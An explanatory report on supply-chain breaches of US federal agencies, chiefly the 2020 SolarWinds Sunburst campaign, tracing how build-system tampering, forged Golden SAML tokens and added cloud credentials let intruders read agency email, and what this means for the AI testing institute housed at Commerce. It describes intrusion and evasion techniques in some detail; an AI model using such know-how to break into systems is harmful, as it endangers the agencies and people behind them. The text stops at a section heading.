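# Supply-chain compromises of US federal agencies, from SolarWinds to BeyondTrust, and what they show about government AI institutes

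## How US agencies depend on software suppliers, and how a supplier becomes a way in

A supply-chain compromise is an intrusion that reaches its target through a supplier's product, service or credentials. US federal agencies have suffered several since 2020. That year, Russian intelligence broke into Treasury, Commerce, Energy and other agencies, in large part through a tampered update to network-monitoring software from SolarWinds. In June 2023, hackers based in China got into email at the State and Commerce departments by impersonating users of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service. In December 2024, Chinese state hackers reached Treasury workstations with a key stolen from BeyondTrust, which sells software for remote technical support.

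Ordinary purchasing exposes federal agencies to compromise through their suppliers. Agencies rely extensively on outside computing products and services, according to *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (D'Souza, 2021), testimony to a House hearing on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Break-ins at the Department of Commerce, which handles trade and statistics, matter to AI governance because the department also houses the US government's centre for testing advanced AI models.

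### How a department is put together

In a federal department, central offices around the secretary set policy and supply common services. Bureaus do most of the work, and many have their own budgets, technicians and purchasing staff. Treasury's headquarters is called Departmental Offices. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Bureaus* lists it alongside the Internal Revenue Service, the Mint, the financial-crimes bureau FinCEN and several others, with 90,000 employees in all.

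The U.S. Department of Commerce's central offices charge its bureaus for services and publish the terms, which show how the department's parts connect. Its *Working Capital Fund Advances and Reimbursements Final Handbook FY 2026* (2026) lists twelve bureaus and an IT portfolio of $2.8 billion a year. One operations centre at the Washington headquarters runs the shared network, connects the building's separate networks, and provides telephone and internet access. The chief information officer's staff also run desktops, email and the help desk for the secretary's office and three smaller bureaus for economic statistics, regional development and minority business. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory, is not listed among the users of these desktop, email and help desk services.

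NIST also has ties to the central Commerce Department. Its staff use the department's purchasing software, it pays a share of the department-wide IT programmes, and its finance office keeps the accounts of the fund that pays for them. So the department's twelve bureaus don't share a single network, but their networks aren't fully isolated. An intruder who gets into one machine may be able to spread to others, which is called lateral movement. How far they could get depends on technical details that departments have good reason not to publish.

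Purchasing at the Commerce Department is just as mixed. The department's acquisition office buys for the secretary's office and for bureaus that have no purchasing authority of their own, and it arranges pooled deals for all of them. Other bureaus sign their own contracts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chief Information Officer* (2017), the order that defines that officer's job, forbids IT contracts without the officer's review and approval, though the officer can delegate the smaller ones. Different people can buy the same popular product for different reasons, so it can end up in many parts of a department.

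### Who oversees security

Responsibility starts inside the department. The law requires the head of each agency to name a chief information officer who reports directly to them (GovInfo, *Public Printing and Documents*, 2024), though at Commerce, under the 2017 order, the officer reports through the deputy secretary. The Commerce officer approves the bureaus' IT budgets and the appointment of their information officers, and rates those officers on a quarter of their annual performance plans. A department-wide security operations centre watches for intrusions, analyses logs and handles the response.

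The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets government-wide security policy and the measures for judging it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, collects incident reports from civilian agencies and issues directives to them. The statute, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 3552. Definitions*, defines a directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency". The next section of the law, in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), excludes national security systems, which include classified networks, from this authority.

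Each large department has an inspector general, independent of its management, who must evaluate its security programme every year or have an outside auditor do so. For fiscal year 2022, the inspectors general judged the programmes of 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective, according to GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). These ratings are rough evidence, since both agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the measures do not track actual security. More recently, in March 2026, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) still reported problems from the year before.

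GAO audits all of these agencies for Congress and has kept federal information security on its high-risk list since 1997. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. ExecutiveGov reported that in 2025 GAO was urging Treasury's chief information officer to close 21 open recommendations, including some on multifactor login and event logging.

Civilian agencies reported 30,659 security incidents in fiscal year 2022, of which only three were classed as major. OMB defines a major incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, foreign relations, the economy or public confidence. Agencies must report major incidents to Congress within days.

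All of these arrangements apply to the agencies. None of the bodies involved runs SolarWinds or BeyondTrust, and an agency's power over a supplier comes mostly from its contract. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) acknowledges that customers rarely control their whole supply chain and have no authority to make every company in it act promptly when something goes wrong.

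### Unclassified and classified networks

Departments that handle classified information keep at least two kinds of network. The unclassified kind carries everyday email, documents and web traffic, connects to the internet, and runs largely on commercial products. Classified networks are separate. At the Commerce Department, a dedicated team runs classified email, telephones, video calls and shared drives, along with the links to SIPRNet, the government's network for material up to Secret, and JWICS, its network for top-secret intelligence.

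Treasury told Congress in a letter, quoted by CyberScoop, that the intruder in the 2024 breach could reach "certain unclassified documents" on users' workstations. Officials also described the 2020 losses as unclassified. That limits the harm, but unclassified networks can still hold internal email, draft decisions and confidential material from companies, as well as passwords and network diagrams that help an intruder go further.

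### Privileged software, tokens and keys

According to CISA, third-party software leaves customers so vulnerable because many products need elevated access to work and many communicate frequently with the supplier's network. The access is often wider than necessary because customers accept broad default permissions at installation. Three kinds of privileged software, meaning software that needs wide access to work, matter most in the federal cases.

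A monitoring tool, for example, checks every few minutes whether each server and router is working and how busy it is. To do this, it often stores login details for those machines. An intruder who controls the tool therefore gets a map of the network and many of the passwords on it. The intruder's traffic is also hard to spot, since a monitoring tool is supposed to contact everything.

A login service is powerful in a different way. An employee signs in once with a password and perhaps a phone code, and the service issues a login token, a signed digital statement of who the user is. The email system accepts this token in place of a password and checks only its signature. Whoever holds the signing key, the secret that produces those signatures, can therefore write a token in the secretary's name and open the secretary's mailbox without a password or phone code.

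Remote-support tools let a technician in another building see an employee's screen and control the mouse and keyboard. An intruder who gains access to the tool can do the same, and the session looks like ordinary help-desk work.

Suppliers also use digital signatures to vouch for their programs. The signer makes a signature with a secret key and publishes a matching key, which others can use to check signatures but not to make them. In code signing, the supplier signs a short mathematical fingerprint of the finished program, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing the program. The check fails if anyone has altered the program since it was signed.

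A supplier's digital signature only guarantees that the software hasn't changed since it was signed. An intruder who gets into the build system, the machines that turn a supplier's source code into the program it ships, can add a backdoor before the signing. A backdoor is hidden code that lets an intruder in without the normal checks. The supplier then signs it along with the rest of the program, and the customer's signature check passes.

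An API key is simpler than a signing key. It is a password for software, a secret string that one program sends to another to prove that it may give commands or fetch data. No person is there to enter a code from a phone, so the string alone is usually enough. A supplier can quickly cancel a stolen API key once it knows of the theft. A stolen signing key causes more trouble because every service that accepts tokens signed with it has to stop doing so, and until then forged tokens pass the same check as real ones.

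### Three routes in

The federal cases follow three routes, and a customer's options differ a good deal from one to the next.

Sometimes attackers tamper with a product before it reaches the customer. The SolarWinds backdoor spread this way, in a compromised update that nearly 18,000 customers received, according to a company estimate cited by D'Souza. Far fewer suffered a serious intrusion, because attackers of this type tend to gain initial access to many systems and then pick the victims they care about. Russian hackers aiming at Ukraine had already used this technique in 2017, when they spread the malware NotPetya through tax-accounting software popular there. It went on to disrupt shipping, finance and healthcare around the world. Attackers can also tamper with the free code that commercial developers reuse. In 2018 researchers found twelve malicious libraries on the official index for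 the programming language Python, some with names like "diango", to catch developers who wanted the popular "django".

The standard advice to install updates promptly backfires when a product has been tampered with, because the customers who follow it are the first to install the backdoor. NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, warns that such attacks undermine trust in patching. Customers can still question suppliers before buying about how they build and check their software. After buying, they can contain the software by giving it the fewest permissions and the least internet access it can work with, and by watching for behaviour that does not fit its job. Agencies had not done much of the questioning by 2020, when GAO found that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted any complete set of basic practices for managing supplier risk.

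In other cases the intruder steals the supplier's own keys or gets into a service that the supplier runs. With BeyondTrust's key, the hackers of 2024 overrode the security of the online service through which technicians reached Treasury staff, and went in the way the technicians did. They had no need to plant anything in a product that Treasury would install. The 2023 email intrusion belongs here too. GAO describes it as the exploitation of a vulnerability, but the vulnerability lay in an environment that Microsoft operates, so State and Commerce had nothing of their own to patch. (CISA keeps the phrase "software supply chain attack" for tampered products, and has a separate name, "trusted relationship" attack, for the abuse of a supplier's existing connection. Supply-chain compromise, the broader term, covers both.)

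When a supplier's key is stolen, the customer depends heavily on the supplier to notice and report the theft. Treasury learned of the stolen key from BeyondTrust, and The Stack's *US Treasury breached after BeyondTrust API key leaked* pointed out that the company had not explained how the key was stolen. A customer can still limit the damage in advance by restricting which machines the service can reach, requiring an employee to approve each session, and keeping its own logs to check the supplier's account of what happened.

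The remaining route is a flaw in a product that the agency runs itself. In May 2023 hackers linked to Russia exploited one in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, on systems at the Department of Energy. Attackers do not need to break into the supplier, because an accidental mistake in the code is enough. The customer also has the most control over this route. An agency can keep a list of what it runs, take exposed machines off the internet and install the fix, and CISA can order every civilian agency to do so by a set date. But intruders who find a flaw before the supplier does can exploit it while no fix exists, and a later fix does not remove those who have already got in.

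Fast patching is the best single defence against a known flaw, but it doesn't protect against a stolen supplier key, and it leaves an agency more exposed when the update itself contains a backdoor.

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. The American one, CAISSI, is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. It leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among those developers. The security of any test results and confidential developer material stored on Commerce systems depends on a department that intruders have already entered through SolarWinds and through Microsoft.

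## How SolarWinds' software updates were turned into a backdoor

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor and manage their servers and routers. About 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers were Orion customers, according to a company filing quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, sent a backdoor to as many as 18,000 Orion customers inside ordinary software updates.

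### From first access to the tampered updates

SolarWinds has given two dates for the start of the intrusion. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity found so far to September 2019. Krebs on Security (2021) gives the day as September 4. By May, investigators had found older traces, and SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the intruders were in its systems at least nine months before October 2019, or by January 2019 at the latest. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) also uses January 2019, citing the company's chief executive. The September date is probably as far back as investigators had traced the intrusion in their first weeks of work.

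The intruders used this time for research. They stole login details, read some employees' email and gathered files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products. Another file may have held data from the company's customer portal, whose databases include customers' names and identifiers for their registered Orion servers. That data would have given the intruders a list of who ran Orion, but SolarWinds could not recover the contents of any of these files.

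In October 2019 the intruders tested their method with a harmless change to Orion's code. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm FireEye, called it a dry run at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The altered version went out to customers in a normal update and nobody raised an alarm, so the intruders knew they could get their own code through SolarWinds' build system and onto customers' machines.

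The intruders began inserting the real backdoor, which FireEye later named Sunburst, on February 20, 2020. SolarWinds signed the first tampered updates in March, and customers could download them from late March to early June. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. They may have had all the access they wanted by then, and each further build gave developers another chance to notice something odd. Customers who had already installed a tampered version still had the backdoor.

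### How the backdoor got a valid signature

Companies keep their source code, the text that programmers write, in a repository that records every change and who made it. Other developers can therefore find any edit made there.

The SVR's hackers tampered with the build, the step that turns source code into the finished program, and left the code repository alone. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they used, which investigators found on a SolarWinds build server. The tool waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version containing the Sunburst backdoor, and put the original back when the build finished. The finished program contained the backdoor, but a developer who opened the source file before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual.

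Much of the tool was designed to avoid failed builds, which developers would investigate. It checked that it was replacing exactly the file it expected and hid warnings that the added code might have triggered. It also let its operators shut it down quietly, because stopping it halfway could have left a damaged file. According to CrowdStrike, the hackers understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool, which fits with the long period of research.

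SolarWinds then signed the result as it would any other release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one tampered component to March 24, 2020. The signature was genuine, so customers' computers accepted it. A careful review of the source code would also have missed the backdoor, because reviewers would have read the clean version. Source review covers what goes into the build and signature checks cover what happens after it, so neither detects code inserted during the build.

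One way to detect tampering during a build is to build the same source code on several separate machines and compare the results. If an intruder has tampered with one machine, its output will differ from the others. After the intrusion, SolarWinds adopted this approach, using three build environments with separate logins. To go unnoticed, an intruder would now have to break into all three and make the same change in each. The other way is to take the finished program apart and read the machine instructions, which is very slow.

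Other software companies were open to the same attack. Mandia told the senators that tampering with the build made the method "more portable" than a change to SolarWinds' own source code. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said that companies across the industry build software in much the same way. He had an obvious interest in making his company look less negligent, but CrowdStrike's analysis supports him, because the attackers' tool watched for a standard Microsoft program that many developers use to build software.

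### How it stayed hidden in customers' networks

After a customer installed the update, Sunburst did nothing for 12 to 14 days. An administrator who watched the new version closely for its first week would have seen Orion working normally. Someone who noticed strange behaviour a month later would have had little reason to connect it with the update.

When the waiting period ended, Sunburst checked the machine for antivirus and analysis tools. It stayed inactive if it found certain ones and disabled others. Then it contacted a server the hackers controlled, using messages disguised as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate feature of the product. It stored the information it gathered in Orion's normal settings files, and very little of its activity stood out from Orion's own.

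The hackers were just as careful when they worked inside a network by hand. They mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country and gave their machines names copied from the victim's network. They usually removed their backdoors once they had working employee logins. FireEye rated their secrecy among the best it had seen.

The government's own detection system, Einstein, monitors traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies' networks, but it did not catch the intrusion either. SolarWinds says the hackers got past federal detection partly by running the operation through servers in the United States. Anne Neuberger, the White House official leading the response, said in the *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) that launching the operation from inside the country made it harder for the government to observe, because US intelligence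 agencies largely can't see into private American networks.

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) gave a more basic explanation for Einstein's failure. The system relied largely on known signs of malicious activity, such as the addresses of servers that hackers had used before, and none were yet known for this operation. CISA's tool for spotting suspicious traffic without such signs also missed the intrusion, as did similar commercial products. Einstein also cannot read encrypted traffic. CISA's acting director testified that more than 90 percent of federal traffic was encrypted, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *At HSGAC Hearing, Portman Presses Witnesses*.

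Using American servers probably did more to hide the hackers from the intelligence agencies, which look abroad, than from Einstein, which would likely have missed an unfamiliar server anywhere. Once investigators had identified the hackers' servers, CISA used Einstein's traffic monitoring to work out which agencies might be affected.

A much simpler measure, a firewall blocking all outgoing connections, would have stopped Sunburst. SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to connect to unknown machines on the internet. CISA agreed that such a firewall would have neutralised the malware, and knew of networks where it had. It added that some agencies may be unable to work under such a rule, and that it would not stop every kind of intrusion. Still, blocking these connections was standard advice from both NSA and NIST, and it worked against a backdoor that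 defeated far more expensive defences.

### Who the hackers chose, and what that means for risk

SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version. That figure is often quoted as the number of victims, which is misleading. Some customers never installed the tampered version, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where Sunburst could not reach the hackers. The hackers seem never to have used the backdoor against most of the remaining customers.

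Sunburst let its operators choose which infected networks to pursue. Its first message to them included a coded version of the infected network's name, and they could reply with a command to continue or to shut down permanently. In February 2021 Neuberger said that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Those known victims were about 0.6 percent of the 18,000 possible ones.

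Other counts are lower. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through Sunburst, and Microsoft saw about 60 victims through its cloud services. The counts differ partly because they cover different groups. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner, said that some victims did not use SolarWinds products at all, and CISA lists the Orion update as only one of the hackers' ways in. If the White House figure includes such victims, 0.6 percent is too high a rate for Orion customers. But it is too low for customers whose backdoor worked, because many of the 18,000 were never reachable. If half of the downloads ended up on internet-connected servers, for example, the rate would be 1.2 percent. There may also be victims whom nobody has found.

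None of these averages says much about the risk to a department like Treasury, because the SVR did not pick its victims at random. A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. CISA's letter counted 101 civilian agencies in the executive branch. Suppose that every one of them received the tampered update and that all nine federal victims were among them. Then about 9 percent of agencies were exploited, roughly fifteen times the overall rate. In reality some agencies surely did not have the affected versions, which would make the rate for those that did even higher. (The comparison is loose, because one department can hold several Orion installations and count as several customers.)

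The hackers had good reasons to be selective about their victims. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, said that they had set up separate infrastructure and methods for each victim, which takes a lot of skilled work. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the committee that his company's analysis pointed to at least 1,000 engineers behind the operation. That number is a guess, and Microsoft had some reason to describe the hackers as formidable, since it was also explaining how they had got into its customers' accounts. But even a very large team cannot work through 18,000 networks by hand. Each additional victim also meant more security staff who might discover the whole operation.

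These limits protected most Orion customers. A regional retailer with the backdoor on its network was probably safe because the SVR had no use for it, but Treasury did not have that protection. GAO describes the victims as customers of high intelligence value, and Neuberger said that many of the companies were technology firms whose products could enable further intrusions. An organisation that a foreign intelligence service wants to spy on should assume that a working backdoor on its network will be used, even though over 99 percent of recipients escaped in this case.

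The other recipients still had to find out whether the SVR had used the backdoor against them. Warner stressed that the hackers had enough access for much more destructive operations. Rubio agreed about the danger but pointed out that everything known by then looked like espionage. Both were right, and it was largely up to the SVR whether the campaign stayed espionage or became a disaster for thousands of companies.

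### How FireEye found it

FireEye, a firm that investigates computer break-ins, discovered the operation and was also one of its victims. In late November 2020, its security staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but the staff learned that this employee had not registered the phone (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*).

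FireEye assigned more than 100 people to the investigation. They soon concluded that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, and the company announced the break-in on December 8. The hackers had taken some of the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences, so the company also released more than 500 countermeasures against those tools. It still did not know how the hackers had got in.

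After the investigators had followed every other lead, the earliest machine with signs of the intrusion was a SolarWinds server, so they took apart the Orion software. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them programs, and the team had to examine over a million lines of low-level machine code. Mandia called this "the last place you'd look for an intrusion." The team found Sunburst, told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day. CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies the day the findings came out.

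FireEye also found a feature in Sunburst that could stop it from running, and worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger it. This made Sunburst nearly useless to the hackers, but did not shut them out of networks where they had already gained other ways in.

The dwell time at SolarWinds, meaning the time between the intruders' entry and their discovery, was about 23 months, counting from January 2019. Customers who installed the first tampered updates had the backdoor for more than eight months. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases from before the discovery that may have been connected to Sunburst. In one, SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security companies investigated suspicious activity but failed to find the cause.

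The discovery looks rather lucky, because it depended on an alert that many companies would have ignored, at a victim with 100 expert investigators to spare. Warner noted that no rule required FireEye to report what it found. He wondered whether the government would still be unaware of the breach if the company had kept quiet, and it might well have been. The SVR's decision to target FireEye, one of the world's best-equipped investigators of break-ins, turned out to harm its operation more than any other choice of target.

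### SolarWinds' earlier failings and the unknown first entry

SolarWinds had security problems well before anyone discovered Sunburst. Criminals had been offering access to its systems for sale since at least 2017. The company had advised customers to disable antivirus tools before installing its software. In November 2019 a security researcher warned it that any hacker could upload malicious files to one of its file servers, and that customers might then download them. The House Oversight Committee (2021) released a 23-page presentation by a former employee, Ian Thornton-Trump, as part of its case for holding private companies accountable. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued SolarWinds over what the company had told investors about its security.

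There is little evidence that these failings led to the intrusion. The insecure file server, for instance, cannot explain Sunburst by itself. A malicious file uploaded directly to the server would have lacked SolarWinds' signature, whereas Sunburst had a valid one because it went through the build. The hackers were also inside the company months before the researcher's warning.

Nobody outside the SVR seems to know how its hackers first got into SolarWinds. The company named three likely possibilities: a then-unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a fake email to an employee. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. Careless security could still have been the cause if the hackers guessed a password. But if they used an unknown flaw in another company's product, SolarWinds was itself the victim of a weakness in its supply chain, and better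 security might not have kept them out.

### The attribution to Russia

Early reports were cautious about who was responsible. FireEye gave the group a neutral label, CrowdStrike declined to connect the malware to any known hackers, and SolarWinds said it had not verified the hackers' identity. In February 2021 Neuberger said only that the hackers were likely of Russian origin. At the Senate hearing a few days later, Smith went further and said Microsoft had seen substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing anywhere else.

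The US government formally blamed the SVR on April 15, 2021, in the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government*, and said its intelligence agencies had high confidence in this judgement. Security companies already knew the SVR's hackers well and call them Cozy Bear or APT29. On the same day, as part of a broader response to Russian actions, the United States expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington and imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking.

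The announcement did not lay out the evidence, so outsiders have to accept part of the case on trust. Private investigators' views make the case easier to accept. Microsoft had its own data from customers' accounts, and Mandiant, FireEye's former investigations business, also attributed the operation to APT29 in May 2022.

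## What the intruders did inside Treasury, Commerce, Energy and other agencies in 2020

In each network the SVR chose to enter through Orion, the Sunburst backdoor gave its hackers control of one monitoring server, which held little that a foreign intelligence service would want to read. The hackers were largely after email, which agencies such as Treasury and Justice kept on Microsoft's servers in Microsoft 365, and they needed several steps to get from Orion to the mailboxes.

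### From an Orion server to the mailboxes

According to CISA's December 2020 alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, Orion typically uses many powerful accounts, and an intruder who takes over its server can gain access to any system that trusts those accounts. That made it fairly easy for the intruders to move from the server to other systems.

The most valuable machine for the intruders to reach was the agency's login server. An organisation can run its own login server and have Microsoft 365 accept the tokens it signs.

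Once the hackers had administrator rights over an agency's user accounts, they could steal the key this server used to sign login tokens. They did so in some of the networks they entered, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, and used the stolen keys to forge tokens. Microsoft's cloud accepted the forged tokens, so the hackers needed no password or phone code. Security specialists call this technique Golden SAML, after the format of the tokens.

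Forged tokens work on any service that trusts the agency's login server. Besides email, CISA lists file storage, travel systems and timecards. But a key stolen from one agency is useless against an agency with a different key, so the SVR had to break into each network separately. (The hackers who read State and Commerce email in 2023 used a key belonging to Microsoft itself.)

The hackers also had a way to sign in without a stolen key. They changed an agency's cloud settings so that Microsoft would trust an additional login server, which they controlled. They could then sign in without touching the agency's own equipment, and the agency might never see a record of it.

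Organisations let approved programs into Microsoft 365 to do jobs such as backing up files, and each program has its own credentials. To keep reading email for months, the hackers added new credentials to programs the agency had already approved, then collected email through the interface that programs use. This produced little evidence. CISA noted that Microsoft did not log such access under every type of licence, so some customers had no record to check.

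Investigators can still detect forged tokens. Most organisations issue tokens that last an hour, so one that lasts 24 hours is suspicious. A token first used at the exact moment it was created is also suspicious, because a real employee takes a few seconds. The most reliable test is to compare Microsoft's records with those of the agency's login server, which has no matching entry for a forged token. An agency can only do this if it has kept both sets of records.

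### Why removing Orion did not remove the intruders

When an agency unplugged its Orion server, it closed the hackers' original entrance. But they could still use a signing key they had already copied to create valid tokens until the agency replaced the key. They could also still use the credentials they had added to approved programs, or any additional login server that Microsoft now trusted. Changing employees' passwords would not have stopped them, because none of these methods depended on a password.

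CISA warned that fixing individual servers and accounts would probably not remove an intruder who had administrator credentials or had forged tokens. It advised victims in that position to treat their entire login system as compromised and rebuild it. It thought that rebuilding the whole network was safest in many cases.

CISA expected an agency to disconnect its network from the internet for three to five days while it removed the hackers, and to rebuild machines as well as accounts. The agency also had to plan this work in secret. The hackers had targeted the email of technical staff and of the people responding to the intrusion, so they might read any plans discussed there. CISA told victims to use other channels.

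### What each agency lost

Some agencies have disclosed much more than others about their losses. The most detailed public statements came from the Department of Justice and a senator briefed by Treasury.

#### Treasury

Treasury staff told Senate Finance Committee staff that the department had suffered a serious breach beginning in July 2020. Senator Ron Wyden said in the committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack* that the hackers had compromised dozens of email accounts and broken into systems in Departmental Offices, Treasury's headquarters. Treasury did not yet know everything the hackers had done or exactly what they had taken.

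Treasury learned about the compromised email accounts from Microsoft, which suggests that the department's own monitoring had missed months of access to its headquarters' email. Wyden also said that the hackers seemed to have stolen encryption keys from government servers. That fits the theft of a signing key, though he did not detail the method. The Internal Revenue Service, which is part of Treasury, reported no evidence that the hackers had got into its systems or affected taxpayers' data.

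#### Commerce

At Commerce, the known victim is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the bureau that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA and Treasury were the first two agencies named publicly. Reuters reported on December 13 that hackers had taken information from both, and CISA issued its order on Orion that evening, according to SC Media's *Disconnect or power down*. The hackers had apparently used forged tokens to monitor NTIA staff email for several months. Much less is known about which accounts they read or whether they reached other parts of the department.

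GAO's 2022 report on the government's response mentions NIST, the Commerce bureau that now houses the US AI institute, only as a writer of security standards and guidance. The report doesn't name the agencies that the hackers compromised, so it doesn't establish whether NIST was one of them. NIST's exposure would have depended heavily on how Commerce arranged its logins in 2020. If NTIA had its own login server, a key stolen there would have opened only NTIA's accounts, but if several bureaus shared a server, the key would have opened accounts at all of them.

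#### Energy

The Department of Energy acknowledged the intrusion within days. In *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), its spokeswoman, Shaylyn Hynes, said the malware was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile.

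Hynes confirmed to The Hill, in *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*, that the hackers had affected the business networks of NNSA, the agency that manages the nuclear weapons. The department had found no effect on NNSA's weapons work. Bryson Bort of the security firm Scythe, an outside expert, thought it highly unlikely that the hackers had crossed into classified networks.

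But the department made that statement five days after the discovery became public, while the investigation was still going on, and the statement was about malware. A hacker who signs in to cloud email with a forged token doesn't need to leave any malware behind, so finding malware only on certain machines does not show what the hackers read.

Politico reported that the campaign had also hit Sandia and Los Alamos, two of the Energy Department's national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. When Vasquez and Sobczak followed up on the report for *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft* (2020), both laboratories referred them to Hynes's statement, which mentioned neither laboratory.

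#### Justice

The Department of Justice learned on December 24, 2020 that hackers had been in its Microsoft email. In a January 2021 statement, the department declared a major incident and said that the hackers might have accessed around 3 percent of its mailboxes, but that it had no indication of any effect on classified systems.

The 3 percent figure made the loss sound smaller than it was. Later in 2021, the Department of Justice disclosed that the hackers had compromised at least one employee's account in each of 27 US attorneys' offices, the regional offices that prosecute federal crimes. In the four offices covering New York State, they had compromised the accounts of at least 80 percent of employees. The department assumed the hackers had access to every email and attachment in the compromised accounts. These could easily include evidence, witnesses' names and plans for cases that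 were not yet public.

The Justice Department believes the hackers had access from about May 7 to December 27, 2020. If so, their access ended two weeks after CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, and removing Orion may have achieved little.

It is less certain that the hackers entered the Justice Department through Orion. In its original 2021 disclosure, quoted in Windows Central's *U.S. attorneys' offices' Microsoft 365 accounts fell victim to SolarWinds attack*, the department blamed the group "responsible for the SolarWinds breach". The current version, last updated in October 2022, refers only to the group responsible for the department's email breach. The wording might have changed because the hackers got in another way, or it might just be more careful drafting. The January statement did link the activity to the SolarWinds campaign, and the SVR remains the obvious suspect under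 either wording.

#### Other departments and the federal courts

Vasquez and Sobczak also listed Homeland Security, State and Defense among the departments that the hackers had reportedly compromised. Other press lists include the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. These reports are plausible, but an agency's inclusion on a list doesn't show how far the hackers got or what they took. Homeland Security's inclusion is the most awkward because CISA is part of that department.

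The federal courts announced in January 2021 that hackers had got into their systems too, according to ABA Journal's *Hackers accessed at least 80% of emails* (2021). The main concern was their electronic filing system, which holds both sealed and public documents. Because the courts are a separate branch of government, CISA's orders to executive agencies do not bind them.

### Nine agencies, or more

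In early January 2021 the government's joint response group believed that hackers had gone on to exploit fewer than ten federal agencies after the initial breach, according to Defense One's *SolarWinds hackers accessed DOJ email* (2021). By February the White House put the number at nine. GAO also gives nine, but it got that figure from an official of the White House's National Security Council, so it doesn't independently confirm the count.

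Press lists tend to be longer than the official count. One common version includes ten agencies: Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Defense, Agriculture, Labor and the National Institutes of Health. Without the names behind the official count, nobody outside government can properly compare the two.

Part of the difference is probably that a press list could include an agency that had installed a tampered update, even if the hackers never used the backdoor there. For example, Vasquez and Sobczak's headline lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power grids and pipelines, as a victim. But one of its commissioners told them the agency had no conclusive evidence that hackers had accessed its systems or taken data. Lists can also count a department and one of its parts separately, as with Energy and NNSA.

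Nine is probably the better figure for agencies that the hackers exploited, but it includes only those where investigators could find an intrusion, and many agencies had poor records to search.

### Ways in that did not involve Orion

The name "SolarWinds hack" is a bit misleading, because the SVR had several other ways in. CISA found cases where the hackers had guessed passwords or tried a few common passwords against many accounts (password spraying). In others they used poorly secured administrator credentials that worked over the internet. CISA also investigated networks that showed signs of forged tokens but no sign of an exploited Orion server.

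In an intrusion investigated by the security firm Volexity, the hackers stole a secret key belonging to a system that asks users for a second login code. As with the forged login tokens, they used the stolen key to get around the check, generating a browser cookie that showed it had already taken place. This let them into the victim's webmail.

The hackers also broke into at least one company that resells Microsoft's cloud services and used that company's access to reach its customers. This was another supply-chain compromise, but it did not depend on SolarWinds' software, so a customer that had never used Orion could still have been exposed through the company that managed its Microsoft account.

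CISA therefore warned organisations not to assume they were safe just because they had never used an affected version of Orion. An agency that stopped looking after finding no Orion on its software list could have missed the same intruders.

In February 2021 it emerged that FBI investigators had found a separate group of hackers, tied to another foreign government, using a different flaw in SolarWinds' software to help break into US government computers. This flaw was not the Sunburst backdoor, and the group did not need to tamper with SolarWinds' updates to use it. A list of agencies with a "SolarWinds breach" could therefore include victims of either operation.

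### The order to disconnect Orion

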